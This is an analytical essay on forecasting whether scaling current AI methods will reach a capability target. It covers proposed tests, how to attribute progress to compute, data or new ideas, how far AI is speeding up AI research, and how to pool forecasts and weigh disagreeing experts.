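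OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents perform in the company's research, shows similarly uneven results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. Since these are all computing tasks, the difference between checkable and uncheckable work can't fully explain the uneven results.

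Each of these tests has confounders. Epoch AI is one small employer with unusual work and its own idea of a good employee. An AI may fail because nobody gave it background that a colleague would have picked up in conversation, although a system that can't ask for what it needs has failed at part of the job. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so if they hand over harder ones as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises.

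Both tests also consist of separate tasks. The earlier jobs question, in which a system does ten randomly chosen remote jobs for three months each, would test memory, reliability, judgement and communication together. A pass by the end of 2028 is fairly likely on the scaling view and unlikely on the sceptical view.

The disadvantage of such a test is that its result comes late. A system that passes will already be close to the target of the sample question, and the dispute will nearly be over. Shorter trials in a few occupations would be less decisive, but they could start now, and a rising pass rate would be informative well before a complete success.

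### Original discovery

In mathematics, most of the results of this test are already available. Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The exponent determines how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, which are square tables of numbers. For two tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes about a trillion operations, the previous best exponent of about 2.37 gives about 3 billion, and 9/4 gives 1 billion. The proof also shows that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

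Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model could not have got the answer by repeating the prevailing opinion in its training data.

Three sceptical claims have turned out to be wrong. The first is that language models can only recombine what people have already written. The second, common among LEAP panellists with low forecasts, is that solving a famous open problem would require an entirely new architecture. The third is that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond human experts, because people have to supply problems with known answers. A proof checker removes that limit because it can confirm a proof nobody has seen before.

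The proofs are not evidence against other sceptical claims. Neither required a model to predict what happens when objects move or to learn from an experiment, so they don't weaken LeCun's argument about the physical world. They don't demonstrate continual learning either, because a project can build up a library of proved results for months while the network stays the same. People had also chosen both problems long ago and stated them precisely, and an expert guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The useless evaluations in METR's update suggest that models are still much worse at deciding which research is worth doing.

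The second discovery adds less evidence than the first, because both follow from the same rapid improvement in checkable mathematics. The next informative result would come from an experimental science. For example, an AI system could choose a question in biology, design the experiments and instruct technicians who contribute no ideas. Independent laboratories could then try to replicate the finding. Success would extend the evidence to a field where results must be checked by slow, expensive experiments rather than by a program.

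### The tests compared

The probabilities in the table are the author's rough judgement, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. Each percentage is the chance that some system built with current methods passes the test by the end of 2028, given that current methods will reach the sample question's target by 2035 (the scaling view) or that they won't (the sceptical view). Ratios above 1 favour the scaling view. The mathematics row instead gives what each view implied in early 2025 for the end of 2026, so hindsight may have affected it. The tests overlap heavily, so multiplying the ratios together would count the same evidence several times.

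| Test and pass mark | Expected on the scaling view | Expected on the sceptical view | Ratio if passed | Ratio if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss and higher scores on existing exams | Pass, 97% | Pass, 93% | 1.04 | 0.4 |
| Next ARC-AGI version: human level in the standard harness | Pass, 75% | Even, 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Time horizon of a working month on clean software tasks | Pass, 90% | Pass, 75% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
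| Time horizon of a working week on messy tasks that experts grade | Pass, 65% | Fail, 25% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Consistency: human level on text and images | Pass, 75% | Even, 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Learning on the job: a new hire's improvement over 12 weeks | Pass, 60% | Fail, 15% | 4 | 0.5 |
| Few examples: an invented skill from as few cases as people need | Pass, 60% | Fail, 25% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Remote work: ten random jobs for three months each | Pass, 70% | Fail, 15% | 4.7 | 0.35 |
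| Discovery in mathematics: a famous open problem (passed in 2026) | Fail, 20% | Fail, 8% | 2.5 | n/a |
| Discovery in an experimental science, replicated | Even, 50% | Fail, 20% | 2.5 | 0.6 |

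## Deciding what caused the progress

A passed test supports the scaling view only if scaling up current methods produced the gain. This is hard to establish because developers may add compute, clean the data, change the training algorithm and attach new tools between one model and the next, and they rarely publish how much each change contributed.

The sample question's rules count reinforcement learning, code and proof checkers as current methods, so the cause of a gain within those limits does not affect who wins. The cause does affect the forecast, because developers can plan to buy more compute but can't plan when someone will have a new idea. If most past gains needed a new idea, a forecast that extrapolates them as a smooth function of compute will be overconfident.

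### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reasoning models are the most disputed case. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On this account, 18 months of gains came entirely from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Scaling advocates infer that scaling had moved to a later stage of training. Sceptics can point out that pretraining, which is what most people had meant by scaling, contributed nothing new in that period. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, and the widespread disappointment with GPT-4.5 a few months later.

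How well the method works depends heavily on the size of the model, which both readings leave out. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts will produce about three successes in 64 attempts, while a model that solves it once in a million will almost never produce any. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work largely because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Reinforcement learning therefore needed scale to be useful, but more pretraining alone would not have produced the same gain with as little compute.

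Reinforcement learning may also have given progress a temporary boost. Suppose a developer uses 1% as much compute for it as for pretraining and increases that amount tenfold each year. After two years the two are equal, and from then on compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that growth in the time horizon, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not shown up yet. A slowdown in 2027 would suggest that part of the recent growth was a one-off.

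### The neurosymbolic reading

Marcus thinks AI already has the ingredient it was missing, *neurosymbolic* methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as equations, logical rules and computer code. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that neural networks are good at learning and weak at generalising, while symbolic systems are the reverse, so each needs the other. By May 2026 Marcus was calling the industry's use of harnesses and symbolic tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. He also cites an experiment in which a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy than the system it was compared with. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he concedes that engineers had built that hybrid for one purpose and that the approach is only a starting point.

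Critics reply that Marcus defines neurosymbolic AI too broadly. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) itself describes the field as a "broad church". If the field includes a language model with a Python interpreter, developers have been building such hybrids for years, including years when Marcus said they were on the wrong path. Some critics accuse him of first claiming that language models are the wrong approach, then retreating to the much weaker claim that a language model counts as neurosymbolic AI if it calls a code interpreter. This accusation is partly unfair, since he wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many.

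The timing of the gains is a bigger problem for Marcus, because a large improvement came before reasoning models had tools. OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024 without the ability to run code. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on hard science and mathematics questions was roughly what ten times the training compute would have produced. Interpreters and proof checkers had also existed for decades, but they became useful to language models only once the models could write programs and proofs worth checking. Marcus has a stronger case with the mathematics of 2026, because a model that could not check its own steps would have struggled to produce millions of lines of correct proof.

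### Measuring an efficiency gain

Researchers divide the credit between added compute and better training recipes by converting recipe improvements into compute. If a new recipe uses C/f compute to match the old one's performance at compute C, its *compute-equivalent gain* is f. Multiplying the compute used by this gain gives the *effective compute*. A developer who uses five times as much compute and a recipe with a gain of four has 20 times the effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, 54% of the increase came from the added compute and 46% from the recipe.

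Most estimates of the gain in training efficiency come from records of released models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a gain of about 3 times a year, but the 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64. The Epoch AI article lists later estimates of up to 20 times a year, and its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Such records can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly on about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over 12 months, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year.

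Estimates can also agree while measuring different things, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues about three nearly equal published rates. One is the rate at which the cost of running a model falls, which the paper attributes mostly to *distillation*, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for 3% of the training compute. This looks like a 33-fold algorithmic gain only because the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

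Some gains grow with scale. Suppose that, above the loss floor, the old recipe's loss falls as C^(−α) and the new one's as C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the efficiency gain is the same at every size. But if α is 0.075 and β is 0.1 (invented figures), the gain grows as C^0.25, so a recipe that is twice as efficient in a small experiment will be 20 times as efficient with 10,000 times the compute. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could therefore reject the idea that would work best on large ones.

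### Dividing the credit

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt old training recipes. They trained networks of up to 29 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

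One change, replacing the LSTM (an older network that reads text one token at a time) with the transformer, did help more at larger scale. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers moved to a lower target loss. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, made up as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
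|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data, from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |

A sceptic can point out that one new architecture, the transformer, accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding another. An advocate can answer that the transformer dates from 2017 and is part of the current paradigm, within which better architectures have mattered much less than compute and data. Both can be right because they measure progress from different dates. In the same study, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, which amounts to zero annual progress.

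The 72% estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ operations to about 10²². A small error in the scaling exponent would change it a lot. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of nine years' gains. Gundlach's team also ran no experiments on data and left out reinforcement learning.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) estimates how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better training recipes. Patel and a co-author trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and replacing the 2019 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Making both changes gave a gain of 1.57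 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, far less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. The split therefore depends on which change is counted first: counting the data first attributes a factor of 12 to data and only 1.25 to the recipe, while counting the recipe first attributes 3.7 to the recipe and about 4 to data. Data contributes more in both cases, but only slightly more when the recipe is counted first.

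Results from small models probably overstate the value of clean text, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. The method also undervalues work on architecture, much of which kept very large training runs from failing. The finding still matters to the dispute. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data. If he is right, rising scores on a type of work may mainly reflect that someone collected examples of it. Scaling would then keep improving performance where good examples exist and disappoint elsewhere, which is much of what sceptics predict.

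### Inputs that could run short

RAND cites a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. That is ten times LeCun's figure for nearly all public text, partly because it allows for training on good text several times. Under Chinchilla's rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so going from 30 trillion to 300 trillion takes 100 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the stock would last a little over three years.

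Compute may not keep growing that fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training runs grew at the same rate, the text would last about five years, but pretraining would also improve more slowly. If the best algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in compute would slow those gains too.

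Changes in architecture could bring the data limit closer. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, argues that mixture-of-experts models need text in proportion to all their parameters, including those idle at any moment, and that their performance is hurt more than that of ordinary models when text is repeated more than about twice in training. Developers are responding with synthetic text and with artificial environments for reinforcement learning. According to the Epoch AI article, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including such environments. Nobody has published a good measurement of how far synthetic text can stretch the supply.

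Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a more serious data shortage, in which AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job and collecting them could take decades. Its author doubts that this would stop progress from accelerating, but expects it to slow progress down. The effect depends on how quickly a system can learn an unfamiliar job from experience, which the 12-week test described earlier would measure better than another estimate of the number of tokens on the internet.

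### When AI does the research

Both camps could claim to be right if a current model invents the next architecture, which is outcome B of the sample question. How soon this might happen depends on how much AI is already speeding up research, and the leading companies' reports differ on that.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the company's chief,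 Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and AI may be doing a great deal just to keep the pace steady. But the index is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's interview remark because it was tracked over time.

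METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what they found. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

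If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Suppose compute and better recipes each contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four without buying compute any faster, recipes have to contribute three. Finding better recipes takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on recipes grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly 10 times the labour.

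Anthropic's staff report about 12, but this may be only weak confirmation. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Other estimates of *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds people up, are much lower. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project compared several estimates for programmers. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Responses to an April survey of Anthropic staff had averaged 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 2 to 20 raises the excess from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from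 Cotra's figure of 10, it would take about five months, but her figure covers research as a whole and not only programming.

Forecasters have struggled with this subject too. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used Wave 4 of its LEAP survey to ask experts about hard programming problems as an indicator of AI's usefulness in AI research. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though the test had only about 15 problems at the time, so it had solved five. The result shows that experts underestimated AI's coding ability, but it doesn't measure how much that ability speeds up research.

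Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By October, AI was writing more than half of the code at Google DeepMind, but about 12% of code changes were made without human help. Anyone who uses this threshold therefore has to choose how to measure automation first.

Researchers also disagree about whether a speed-up can cause further speed-ups. In a common model, each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and progress accelerates without extra compute if r is above 1. The Epoch AI article reports estimates of r both above and below 1, and leans towards compute being a strong bottleneck because so many past gains needed larger training runs. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed neither a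 bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic.

The kind of research AI does matters as much here as the amount. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that much of the past improvement in pretraining data came from work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, filtering the text in different ways and measuring the results. An AI that only does this is improving the current recipe, which belongs under outcome A. Outcome B would require it to supply the central idea for a new component.

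### Experiments that would separate the causes

The cleanest experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The table gives the result to expect if a single cause was responsible.

| Experiment | If scale did the work | If a new idea did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the old recipe with the new compute budget | It nearly matches the new model | It falls far short |
| Run the new recipe with the old budget | It does little better than the old model | It keeps most of the gain |
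| Take away the new model's code and proof checker | It keeps most of the gain | It loses most of the gain, if the tools were the idea |
| Give the old model today's tools | It improves little | It catches up, if the tools were the idea |

Mixed results are likely. Suppose the old model passes 20% of a set of messy tasks. The old recipe with 100 times the compute passes 35%, the new recipe with the old compute passes 25%, and the new recipe with 100 times the compute passes 70%. Compute alone adds 15 points and the recipe alone adds 5, but together they add 50, so 30 points come from combining them. The sceptics would be right that the old recipe was not enough, but the new one also needed scale, as the advocates claimed. The next forecast would then need to estimate how far the new recipe keeps improving with more compute.

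We need to test separately whether better data caused the progress. If new training examples caused a gain, the gain should be largest on tasks that resemble those examples and small on tasks invented after training.

Outsiders can run such experiments only on a small scale. The largest models in the Dwarkesh Podcast study used 10¹⁹ operations, and training a leading model takes tens of millions of times as many. A developer could do much better without paying for a second giant training run. It could train a series of smaller models on the old recipe, use the scaling law to predict what that recipe would achieve with the new budget, and give the prediction to an arbiter before testing the new model. The gap between the prediction and the new model's result would be an estimate of how much the changes in recipe and data added at full size.

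## Deciding how much weight each view should get

A forecaster who can't tell which view is right can still give a single probability that AI will reach the target by a certain date. She estimates how likely each view is to be right, then averages the views' forecasts using those estimates as weights.

### Mixing the two views

Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching the target by the end of 2032 if the scaling view is right. The chance is below 100% because developers may need more time. If the sceptical view is right, the chance is 15%, because somebody may find the missing idea quickly. Let *w* be the weight on the scaling view, meaning the probability that it is right. Then

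P(target by 2032) = w × 60% + (1 − w) × 15%

With equal weights, the forecast is 37.5%. All of these figures are invented.

Suppose a system takes a test that it had a 60% chance of passing if the scaling view is right and a 20% chance if the sceptical view is right. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%), so the odds on the scaling view rise from 1:1 to 3:1. Its weight rises to 75% and the forecast to about 49%. A fail has a ratio of 0.5 (40% divided by 80%), which lowers the weight to 33% and the forecast to 30%.

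A second pass with a ratio of 3 would raise the weight to 90% and the forecast to about 56%, but only if the two results are independent once we know which view is right. If both tests measure the same ability, nearly every system that passes one will pass the other. After the first pass, the chance of a second might be 95% on the scaling view and 90% on the sceptical view. The second ratio is then 1.06, and the forecast stays at about 49%. If the tests overlap less and the chances are 80% and 50%, the ratio is 1.6 and the forecast rises to 52%.

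The table shows how the forecast depends on the starting weight.

| Starting weight on the scaling view | Before any test | After one fail | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| 80% | 51.0% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

The starting weight matters more than any one of these results. The forecasts in the top and bottom rows begin 31.5 points apart and are still 30 points apart after one pass and 21 after two. Even equal starting weights depend on how the forecaster counts views. If she treats LeCun's, Marcus's and Sutton's objections as three separate views and gives each the same weight as the scaling view, she starts at 26% instead of 37.5%.

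The forecasts within each view matter as much as the weights. As long as they stay at 60% and 15%, no evidence about which view is right can take the overall forecast outside that range. Someone who thinks the scaling view implies 80% by 2032, rather than 60%, gets an overall forecast of 64% after one pass instead of 49%. That 15-point difference is larger than the 11 points added by the pass itself. A pass may also change the forecast within a view. If a system learns a job well in 2028, an advocate of the scaling view might raise her forecast from 60% to 70%, which would take the overall forecast to 56% without a second test.

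### Averages and odds

Statisticians call this weighted average a *linear pool*. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds. For 60% and 15% it gives 34%, close to the linear pool's 37.5%. The two rules differ much more when someone is nearly certain. If the lower figure were 0.1%, the linear pool would give 30% and the geometric mean 4%.

The right rule for combining probabilities depends on where they come from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows this by working out the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging, also called the linear pool, is correct when exactly one of several cases holds and each number is the right probability for its case. The two views fit this description, so averaging is the right way to combine them.

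Averaging people's overall estimates can mislead when each person has evidence the other lacks. Suppose two researchers each start by giving outcome A of the sample question a 20% probability. One observes a trial in a law firm and the other an unrelated trial in a hospital, and each moves to 40%. Each has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.67. If the evidence is independent, both ratios apply and the combined probability is 64%, while any average of their estimates would be 40%.

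The geometric mean of people's odds can be correct when they are overconfident. Suppose two people start from even odds. Each gathers separate evidence that justifies odds of 2 to 1, but both report 4 to 1. Their combined evidence justifies 4 to 1, which is the geometric mean of their reports.

Forecasters rarely know which of these situations they are in, so they also look at how the rules have performed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that averaging log-odds typically beats averaging probabilities on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts' very low probabilities. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes this as a weakness, since one unreliable person can then move the result as far as they like. If nine panellists say 30% and a tenth says 0.0001%, averaging the probabilities gives 27%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 10%.

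The essay also points out that averaging log-odds may produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A forecaster can rescale the figures to total 100%, but the probability of an outcome then depends on whether anyone asked about the others. This would be a nuisance for the sample question, which has four outcomes.

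A commenter on the essay simulated experts who all follow the same stream of news but stop at different, unknown times. The most extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts with the latest news, and averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities. The simulation may describe a panel of generalists who follow AI closely, but it poorly describes committed advocates and sceptics, whose extreme numbers may come from conviction. Averaging probabilities suits a panel of advocates and sceptics better, because it can improve calibration when individual forecasters are overconfident, according to research reviewed in *Forecast combinations* (2022).

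Some tournaments have improved the scores of their pooled forecasts by *extremizing*, which means pushing the forecasts further from 50%. In the 2022 tournament, this would have worsened the forecast of a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which did happen. Pooling the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% by the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.5%. Multiplying the log-odds of that forecast by 1.5, a moderate amount of extremizing, lowers it to 1.0%.

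Tammet and colleagues prove that, with two estimates, the average and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. The choice between them therefore doesn't matter to someone who will act only if the target is more likely than not, but it can matter a great deal to a government that would act at 20%.

### Deferring to people who disagree

A forecaster also has to decide how much to change their estimate when someone equally well informed reaches a different one. Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly disagree about a probability under certain conditions, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) lists. Both people must be rational, meaning that they update correctly on evidence, and must have started from identical priors. Their current probabilities and their rationality must also be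 common knowledge, so that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic, and it clearly fails in the dispute about methods, where people start with very different weights on the scaling view. The theorem still shows that an opinion can be evidence. If an engineer at an AI company becomes more optimistic after using an unreleased model, an outsider should move towards the engineer's estimate, because the engineer has seen evidence the outsider hasn't. The outsider has less reason to do so when both have read the same public results.

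Philosophers study that second situation as *peer disagreement*. Thomas Kelly (2006) counts people as epistemic peers on a question if they have seen the same evidence and arguments and are equals in general virtues such as intelligence and honesty. On the *equal-weight view*, peers should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own.

Adam Elga defends splitting the difference with an example about a horse race. Two friends who are equally good at judging close finishes watch the same race and disagree about which horse won. If each could reasonably be 70% sure of being right, then after many such disagreements each could conclude, without ever learning a result, that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge. Elga finds this absurd. David Christensen is also sympathetic to splitting the difference.

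Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that giving peers' views equal weight ignores the original evidence. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis 80% and a peer gives it 20%, and the evidence actually supports 20%. If both move to 50%, the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misread it. In another example, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misread it as supporting 70% and 90%. If they both settle on 80%, that belief is reasonable under the equal-weight view. Two employees of the same AI company, or two long-standing critics of it, could easily reassure each other in this way.

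Kelly thinks many of us are too confident about controversial subjects, and he does not conclude that people should ignore their peers. He also accepts that someone who knows only the two opinions, and not the evidence behind them, may reasonably split the difference. A minister's adviser who can't judge what a benchmark measures is in that position. A forecaster who has studied the benchmarks has further evidence and should use it.

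He also argues that the equal-weight view depends on the strong assumption that any body of evidence justifies exactly one probability. If the evidence supports a range of probabilities, two people with slightly different estimates could both be reasonable, and neither would have to change their estimate. This could easily apply to the dispute about methods, because nothing settles exactly what starting weight to give the scaling view.

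Elga argues that his view wouldn't force people to suspend judgement on everything controversial, because how far you should defer depends on how likely you thought the other person was to be right before either of you considered the question. People who disagree about politics usually disagree about many connected issues, so they don't regard each other as peers. The same is true of an advocate and a sceptic who also disagree about what benchmarks measure and whether language models understand anything. But if each uses those connected beliefs to dismiss the other, neither will learn from the other's opinion. They can do better by judging each other on matters outside the dispute, such as how accurate their forecasts on other subjects have been.

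The weight the forecaster gives a colleague's view can change her forecast substantially. Suppose she puts 75% on the scaling view from her own reading of the evidence, and an equally well-informed colleague puts 25% on it. If she ignores the colleague, her forecast for 2032 stays at 49%. It falls to 41% if she gives her own estimate twice the weight of the colleague's, to 37.5% if she weights the two equally, and to 26% if she adopts the colleague's estimate outright. Equal weighting would cancel the effect of the test she has just counted. She should at least publish her estimate from before she heard the colleague's, so that readers don't count the colleague's view twice.

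### Track records, expertise and interests

Good forecasters of short-range events may deserve extra weight, but nobody knows how much. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighing forecasting skill against technical expertise. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a similar point about estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters may know too little about the subject, and experts may be biased towards thinking the risks are high.

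Weighting forecasters by their track records has improved accuracy in short-range tournaments, but Sarma and colleagues describe extending this to long-range questions as an open problem. AI experts forecast benchmarks better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, by a likelihood ratio of about 4 after allowing for correlated outcomes. If the experts give an outcome 40% and the superforecasters give it 20%, equal weights produce 30% and weights of 4 to 1 produce 36%. A forecaster who thinks there is only an even chance that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to the question of methods should say 33%, halfway between the two.

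Technical expertise is most useful for estimating likelihood ratios. An engineer who has worked on harnesses can say whether a high score on a puzzle game came from the model or from the software around it. That knowledge helps less with choosing a starting weight, where the history of other technologies may be just as relevant. A panel could therefore ask specialists for the ratios and a wider group for the starting weights.

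A statement should get less weight when the speaker has an interest in the outcome and would probably have said the same thing even if it were false. Suppose the head of an AI company would predict AGI within two years 90% of the time if it were coming and 75% of the time if it were not. The prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability to only 55%, even if the speaker is sincere. A statement against the speaker's interest can count for much more. If the same executive would publicly admit to a fundamental obstacle 20% of the time if there were one and 2% of the time if there were not, the admission would have a ratio of 10. The same rule applies to sceptics, who have reputations and sometimes companies to protect. When Chollet said that o3 would require people to update their intuitions about AI, his statement was stronger evidence than similar praise from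 someone who had always expected scaling to work.

### Errors in weighing the evidence

Agreement among many people is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise, says that a group's average judgement approaches the truth as the group grows, provided that its members are right more often than not and their errors are uncorrelated. Members of each camp read the same essays and often work together, so their errors are probably correlated. If the errors of 200 survey respondents have a correlation of 0.3, their answers provide about as much information as those of three independent people. The 76% of AAAI's respondents who doubted scaling should therefore count as a few independent opinions.

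The best-known forecasts are also a biased sample, because journalists often quote the earliest and latest dates. Bostrom and colleagues note that the highest estimate in a group tends to be too high, and that the expected error grows with the size of the group. The same logic applies to both of these dates. If 100 people forecast the arrival of AGI with independent errors whose standard deviation is five years, the earliest date will on average be about 12 years too early, and the latest about 12 years too late, even if the group is unbiased.

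Arguments can overlap as well as people. Suppose an advocate describes two routes to the target. One needs skill on checkable tasks to transfer to messy work (a 50% chance) and compute to keep growing (60%). The other needs the same transfer and a large speed-up from AI research (60%). Each route has a 30% chance of working. Treating them as independent gives a 51% chance that at least one works, but the formula that Tammet and colleagues use for arguments with a shared premise gives 42%:

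P(at least one) = c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s

Here c₁ and c₂ are the chances of the two routes, and s is the chance of the premise they share. If every route needs the transfer, the total can't exceed 50%, however many routes the advocate adds. Sceptics make the same mistake when they list five obstacles that would all disappear if models could learn on the job.

Another error is to update on news that both views predicted. Ten more rises in benchmark scores, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would appear to raise the weight on the scaling view from 50% to 64%. But once a trend is established, both views predict that it will continue, so most of those ratios should be even closer to 1. Forecasters can also count old news twice. Anyone who chose a starting weight after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has probably already taken it into account and shouldn't multiply by its ratio.

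The last error is to consider only the two views. Suppose a forecaster gives each of them 45% and gives the other 10% to the possibility that governments stop the largest training runs, which would leave a 2% chance of reaching the target by 2032. Her forecast is 34%, not far from the original 37.5%. Then two years pass without a more capable model. The chance of that was 2% on the scaling view, 5% on the sceptical view and 50% if governments intervened. The weight on intervention rises to 61% and the forecast falls to 12%. With only the two original views, the forecast would have fallen to 28%, because a possibility with no weight can't gain any. In practice she would also check whether governments had intervened.

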